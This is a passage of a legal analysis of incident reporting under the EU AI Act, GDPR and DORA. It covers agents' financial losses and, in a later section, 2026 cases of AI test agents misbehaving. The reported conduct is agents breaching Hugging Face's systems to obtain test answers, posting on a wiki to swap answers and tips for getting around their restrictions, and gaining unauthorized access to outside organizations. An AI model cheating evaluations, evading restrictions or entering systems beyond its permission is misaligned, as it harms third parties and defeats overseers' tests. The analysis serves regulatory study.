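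Customers will also be able to cap the amount per transaction or per period. By default, an increase made through an app or by phone will take effect only after four hours. Parliament and the Council designed this delay to stop fraudsters, but it would also slow down an agent that tried to raise its own limit.

A refund can change whether a loss is a serious incident, just as a backup can after a deletion. If the bank repays the couple, they have their savings back and the bank loses €62,000, which doesn't threaten its business. But Freshfields reports that the new regulation will let banks defer some refunds for up to 15 business days, or about three weeks. That is longer than Article 73 usually allows for reporting, so a provider that had to report such losses might have to decide whether the harm was serious before anyone knew who would bear the loss.

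### What financial firms report

Banks, insurers and other financial firms have their own reporting duty under Article 19 of the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the EU's law on the security of their computer systems. They must report major IT incidents to their supervisors. If a bank's own agent sent thousands of customers' payments to the wrong accounts, that could well be a major incident. The couple's transfer probably would not be, because the bank's systems worked normally and carried out an instruction that looked genuine.

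DORA also helps with the argument about property. Its Article 18 requires firms to classify incidents partly by data losses and by economic impact, including direct and indirect costs. Article 3(49) of the AI Act, which EU legislators passed less than two years later, mentions neither lost data nor lost money.

The two laws overlap where a financial firm uses a high-risk AI system. Paragraph 61 of the European Commission's draft covers two uses from Annex III, scoring people's credit and assessing risks and prices for life and health insurance. For systems of financial entities that already report under DORA, the draft would require AI Act reports only of category (c) infringements. The Commission's examples are a lending model that uses postcodes and systematically rejects applicants from mostly minority neighbourhoods, and an insurer's tool that infers genetic predispositions from pharmacy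 purchases and raises people's premiums without their consent.

Paragraph 61 carelessly refers to AI systems that "are considered financial entities", though only companies can be financial entities. The sensible reading is that the exception covers a bank that provides its own scoring system. A software company that sells such a system to banks has no DORA reporting duty of its own, so, like the water utility's supplier, it should still have to report all four harms. In practice, extending DORA to AI developers may affect them more than this reading does. PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026) reports that European regulators have signalled that DORA could reach specialist AI companies as banks grow more dependent on them.

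Together, these rules make the debate about money and property less important for Article 73 than it first appears. The debate still matters for scoring systems from outside suppliers and, under Article 55, for the most capable general-purpose models.

### Many small losses

An agent that wastes €30 once has done no serious harm, but it may make the same mistake for thousands of people. In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) criticize the Commission's draft guidance for assuming that one system fails on one occasion. They want it to cover harm that arises from interactions between systems and harm that builds up over many occurrences. In Germany's fuel market, they write, pricing algorithms began reacting to each other and prices rose without explicit coordination. During the "Flash Crash" of 2010, automated trading systems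 reacted to each other and market value fell by nearly a trillion dollars within minutes.

The Act partly addresses this criticism, because an incident need only lead to the harm "directly or indirectly", even if other systems act in between. If a faulty purchasing agent places absurd orders and other firms' agents respond by buying up stock at inflated prices, the first agent is still a cause of those firms' losses.

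The critics are right about the fuel market, which is a harder case. Article 3(49) requires an incident or malfunctioning of "an AI system", and each pricing algorithm may have done exactly what its provider intended. The but-for test also fails if prices would still have risen with any one of the algorithms removed. The Commission could instead ask whether the harm would have occurred without the whole group, but it would then have to decide which providers must report. Even then, drivers who pay a few cents more per litre suffer only a financial loss.

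Repeated mistakes by one agent are easier to fit into the definition. Suppose a faulty update makes a shopping agent buy one unwanted €30 item for each of 50,000 users. This single malfunction causes €1.5 million in losses. The Act does not specify that the harm must be serious for any one owner, and under the Commission's footnote, assessors should consider scale and scope. But the draft's factors mostly concern a particular piece of property and the people who depend on it, and no user here has lost more than €30. Adding up the losses is the better approach because the Commission wants reports to reveal "potentially harmful patterns", which often cannot be seen in a single case.

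Now suppose there was no faulty update, and the agent misreads one order in a thousand. Over 50 million orders it makes the same 50,000 mistakes and wastes the same €1.5 million. The draft counts a significant drop in accuracy as a malfunction, but this agent's accuracy never dropped, and its provider may have published the error rate. Each mistake could still be an incident, but all of them together are difficult to treat as a single incident. The Commission could say that mistakes with a common cause count together, but it would also need to say whether a steady error rate is such a cause.

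## When agents enter other people's systems: the OpenAI cases of 2026

The agents in the earlier cases mostly harmed the people who used them. In 2026, agents that OpenAI itself was running entered or misused systems belonging to outsiders. The known damage was small, but the cases started the first real dispute about what the maker of a powerful model must report under the Act.

### What happened and what OpenAI reported

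Hugging Face is a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026 it announced that an autonomous agent had breached its systems, and five days later OpenAI disclosed that its agents were responsible. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports that OpenAI was testing how well the agents, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model, could carry out cyberattacks. The agents compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure to get the test answers. Arnold and Llerena describe the financial harm as limited and mention no physical injury.

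OpenAI reported this breach to the AI Office. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* confirms the report but gives no date for it.

The second case became public on 4 September, when researchers revealed that thousands of OpenAI's agents had been posting on DSEwiki, a German-language programming wiki that anyone can edit. The agents left roughly 18,000 messages there. According to an AFP story in the Deccan Chronicle, *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site* (2026), they used the site to swap answers to test questions and tips for getting around their restrictions.

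Accounts differ on whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident. Asked about it on 7 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said, "We have indeed received an incident report." But Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face breach and not the wiki incident. Regnier may have been referring to the earlier Hugging Face report. Euractiv's account is probably right, because it is more recent and compares the cases directly.

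The third case concerns RubyGems, a registry from which developers download software. On 11 September, independent researchers published evidence that OpenAI's agents had targeted it in May and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the case and was in contact with OpenAI, but that OpenAI had filed no formal report.

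### Is a personal data breach a serious incident?

None of the three cases is known to have caused death, injury or an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It is doubtful that category (d) applies, because it is unclear whether data count as property. That leaves category (c), the infringement of Union-law obligations intended to protect fundamental rights.

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, contains many such obligations because it exists largely to protect everyone's right to the protection of their personal data under Article 8 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights. So if an agent exposes or destroys people's data, category (c) is the obvious category to consider.

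However, a "personal data breach" does not necessarily infringe the GDPR. The term describes a failure of security that leads to the destruction, loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorized access to it. A company can suffer one despite taking every reasonable precaution. In *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), a case about a hack of Bulgaria's tax authority, the Court of Justice held that unauthorized access does not by itself prove that the security was inadequate, though the organization holding the data must prove that it was adequate. Category (c) requires the infringement of an obligation, so a personal data breach alone does not satisfy it.

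Category (c) has no threshold of seriousness, so on the broad reading any infringement of the GDPR's security rules would count as a serious incident if an AI system's failure led to it.

This reading matters most for deletions. Article 32 of the GDPR lists the ability to restore access to personal data quickly after an incident among the security measures a company should take as appropriate. A company that lets an agent wipe its customer records and has no backup has probably infringed this article, whether or not the records are property. The deletion of PocketOS's reservations would have raised the question of an infringement if the GDPR had applied to them and nobody had found a copy. The Ghent accounting firm's ledgers would raise it too, but only where they concern individual clients, because the GDPR does not generally protect data about companies.

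The European Commission prefers a narrow reading. Paragraph 26 of its draft would make infringements reportable only if they "significantly interfere" with Charter rights on a large scale. It argues that without a filter, authorities would receive many reports that require no action. Its examples under this heading all concern discrimination. Privacy comes up only later, in the example of the insurer's tool that infers genetic predispositions.

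Three invented cases show how far apart the readings are:

- An agent sends one customer's invoice to another because its user never set up basic access controls. On the broad reading, this could be a serious incident. On the Commission's reading, it is not.
- An agent irretrievably deletes the records of every patient at a hospital that kept no backup. This qualifies on both readings.
- An agent publishes the new address of a woman who is hiding from a violent former partner. The interference with her rights is grave, but it affects one person, so paragraph 26 seems to exclude it.

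The first case supports the Commission, because a single invoice does not call for an early warning. The third shows that the Commission's filter is too coarse. The term "serious incident" reasonably implies that trivial infringements do not count, but Article 3(49) does not require large-scale harm, and categories (a) and (d) can both apply to a single victim. A court could keep the requirement of significance and drop the requirement of scale, which would be the better reading.

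### The separate 72-hour notice

The GDPR has a separate reporting duty that applies whether or not the event is a serious incident under the AI Act. Article 33 requires the controller, the organization that decides why and how to use the data, to notify the data protection authority of a personal data breach within 72 hours, where feasible, of becoming aware of it. The controller need not notify the authority if the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. If the risk is high, Article 34 generally requires the controller to tell the people affected as well.

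The GDPR's duty therefore has a shorter deadline, and it is easier to trigger because it depends on risk rather than actual harm. If the agents had reached personal data at Hugging Face, then Hugging Face, not OpenAI, would normally have had to notify the data protection authority, as the controller of its users' data. OpenAI might also have become a controller if its agents had collected the data, but that is less clear. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that most of the known attacks by runaway agents exposed no personal data.

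A single event can require both a GDPR notice and a report under the AI Act. The European Commission acknowledges this overlap in paragraph 64 of its draft but postpones deciding how the two duties fit together. Until it decides, a company should not assume that the GDPR notice replaces the AI Act report, because the two go to different authorities and serve different purposes.

### Reporting on models under Article 55

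OpenAI's agents were running in its own tests and were not high-risk products on sale, so the duty in Article 73 is of little use here. The relevant duty is in Article 55(1)(c), which requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay".

This duty has a gap because, under Article 3(49), the failure must be that of an AI *system*, and a model is only one component of a system. In paragraph 50 of its draft, the Commission admits that the definition covers only systems and refers model providers to two other documents.

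Paragraph 103 of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) applies the four harms of Article 3(49) to models. It also adds "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure", which the Act's definition does not mention. These include cyberattacks and the theft of the model's parameters. The guidelines do not bind providers or the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

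The other is the Code of Practice, a voluntary code that both OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. In its chapter on safety and security, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set these deadlines under Commitment 9:

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---:|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
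| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The time runs from when the provider learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. The first report must describe the harm, the victims, the chain of events and the provider's response. The provider must then send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days after that.

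Commitment 9 repeats category (c) without setting a minimum scale. The Commission's narrow reading does not formally apply here, because its draft guidance does not cover reports on models. A model provider that follows the Code literally would therefore have to report even a small GDPR infringement caused by its model. The AI Office is unlikely to want such reports, but it has not yet ruled out requiring them.

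The Commission published a reporting template on 4 November 2025, with fields that follow Commitment 9, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. In *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the law firm act legal writes that it would have expected a field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. The firm also stresses that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Similarly, OpenAI's report on Hugging Face does not prove that OpenAI had to file one.

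### Did OpenAI have to report the three cases?

The Hugging Face hack is the strongest case. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Fischer and Presta cite the same article to support the view that the Act's definition in Article 3(49) arguably does not cover the hack, since none of the four harms clearly occurred. These positions are compatible because the hack may fall outside that definition and still be a serious cybersecurity breach under the guidelines and the Code.

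The dispute is then about whether the Commission may add cybersecurity breaches as a category of serious incident. The Act lists four harms that do not include them, and the Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority over any competing interpretation. The Commission can respond that Article 3(49) defines "serious incident" only for AI systems, so something has to fill the gap for models, and that Article 55 already requires providers to reduce systemic risks and secure their models. The Commission's argument is reasonable, but a provider contesting a fine would have a credible case.

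It is also unclear whether the guidelines cover cyberattacks carried out by a model. They refer to breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure", which could mean only attacks *on* the model. The Code more clearly covers the attack on Hugging Face, because it includes breaches that result from the involvement of the provider's model. OpenAI knew its models were involved by 21 July at the latest, so its initial report under the Code was due by 26 July. Outsiders can't tell whether the report was on time without knowing its date.

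The wiki case is much weaker. *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (Hennis, 2026) places it below the Act's threshold, and that seems right. Anyone may edit DSEwiki, so posting 18,000 unwelcome messages there is not obviously a security breach. There is no sign that the agents exposed personal data. Cleaning up the site takes work, but on the known facts the damage is not serious harm to property.

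Whether the RubyGems case was reportable depends on facts that OpenAI disputes. There was nothing to report if OpenAI's account is correct, and even if the researchers are right, the agents attempted an attack, which is not yet a breach. Euractiv's headline states that OpenAI failed to report the case as EU rules require. This goes further than the article, which acknowledges that the law is unclear about how severe an incident must be. Euractiv also suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting the reporting duty fairly narrowly, since it reported only the most serious known case. That is plausible, and the narrow interpretation is defensible for the other two cases under the current wording.

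### Does the Act cover models still in testing?

OpenAI could raise a more basic objection, that the Act does not apply to a model before its release. Article 3(63) excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market" from the definition of a general-purpose model. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) treats this as a structural loophole, because laboratories may run their most dangerous tests on models they have not released and may never release. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) likewise reports that lawyers consider such testing outside the Act's scope.

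If a company does release a model, the Commission's guidelines define its lifecycle as beginning with the main training run and including all later development by the provider, before and after release. Providers must assess and reduce systemic risks throughout this lifecycle. They must also notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk before training ends if they can foresee that it will meet the threshold. These duties would make little sense if the Act did not apply to anything that happened before release.

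The answer works less well for a model that stays in the laboratory, because its lifecycle does not lead to the market and Article 3(63) explicitly excludes models used for research before release. Article 2(8) exempts research and testing before release more generally, but not "testing in real world conditions". One could argue that a test becomes real-world testing when it spills over into another company's servers. But the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, and a model's escape hardly fits that definition.

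The outcome of the Hugging Face case may not depend on this point, because GPT-5.6 Sol was apparently already public. If it was on the EU market, tests of it were part of its lifecycle, and OpenAI could not rely on the exclusion merely because a second, unreleased model was also involved. The AI Office would find it harder to pursue an incident involving only an unreleased model.

### The Commission's inquiries

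The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over model providers on 2 August 2026, about two weeks after the Hugging Face disclosure. On 29 August, Huxiu reports, Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen confirmed that the Office had sent its first requests for information to providers of the most advanced models. On 9 October, according to Constantin, she told the Act's Scientific Panel that the requests covered security, among other topics, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

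A few days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organizations. An Anthropic model had gained unauthorized access to three organizations. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient. Virkkunen announced that enforcement had begun in a speech in Dublin on 14 October, but did not name either company.

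Uuk reported on 24 November that the Commission had since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Neither Uuk nor Fischer and Presta, writing on 30 November, reports any finding that either company broke the law.

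The Commission would not need to ask how many incidents there had been if the reporting duty worked well. If the replies do not satisfy the Commission, it can evaluate the models itself, order safety measures, withdraw a model from the market or impose fines. Fining a company for an unreported incident would probably bring the meaning of "serious incident" before the Court of Justice.

### Dangerous events that do little damage

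Even clearer definitions of the four harms would leave out some of the events that regulators most need to know about. An agent that breaks into a company's systems and copies a few test answers causes little damage, but the break-in shows what the next version might do. Arnold and Llerena raise this objection to American state laws, under which most reporting categories also require actual harm. They argue that if only disasters are reportable, the reports add little to what governments already know. They would base reporting on how much an event reveals about a model's dangerous capabilities or a company's weak safeguards.

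Other EU laws already work partly in this way. Under the GDPR, the duty to report a data breach depends on risk, and the NIS2 Directive covers incidents that are merely capable of causing severe disruption. The OECD has a separate term, "AI hazard", for an event that could have led to harm. The AI Act requires actual harm, although these models were available when it was drafted.

They had some reason to. Potential harm is a vague threshold, and almost any unexpected action by a capable agent could have caused harm in other circumstances. A strict duty to report every such action could overwhelm the AI Office with reports and most burden the companies that test their models most thoroughly, because they would find the most to report. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies report less urgent events periodically and in aggregate, which would reduce both problems.

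The Code of Practice partly covers these cases through its concept of a near miss, when a serious incident could have happened but did not. The Code requires providers to consider near misses when they identify systemic risks. A near miss that suggests an unacceptable risk is also a ground for reassessing the provider's whole safety framework. If the provider then changes the framework, it must send the AI Office the new version and an explanation of the changes within five business days of confirming it.

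The Code does not require a separate report on a near miss. A company must send the AI Office data on near misses only if they form part of a pattern connected to a serious incident that it is already reporting. If the researchers are right about RubyGems, the attempted attack was arguably a near miss, and OpenAI should have taken it into account internally. But OpenAI could have complied with Commitment 9 without telling the AI Office. A regular summary of near misses would close much of this gap, and the Commission could propose one when it next revises the Code.
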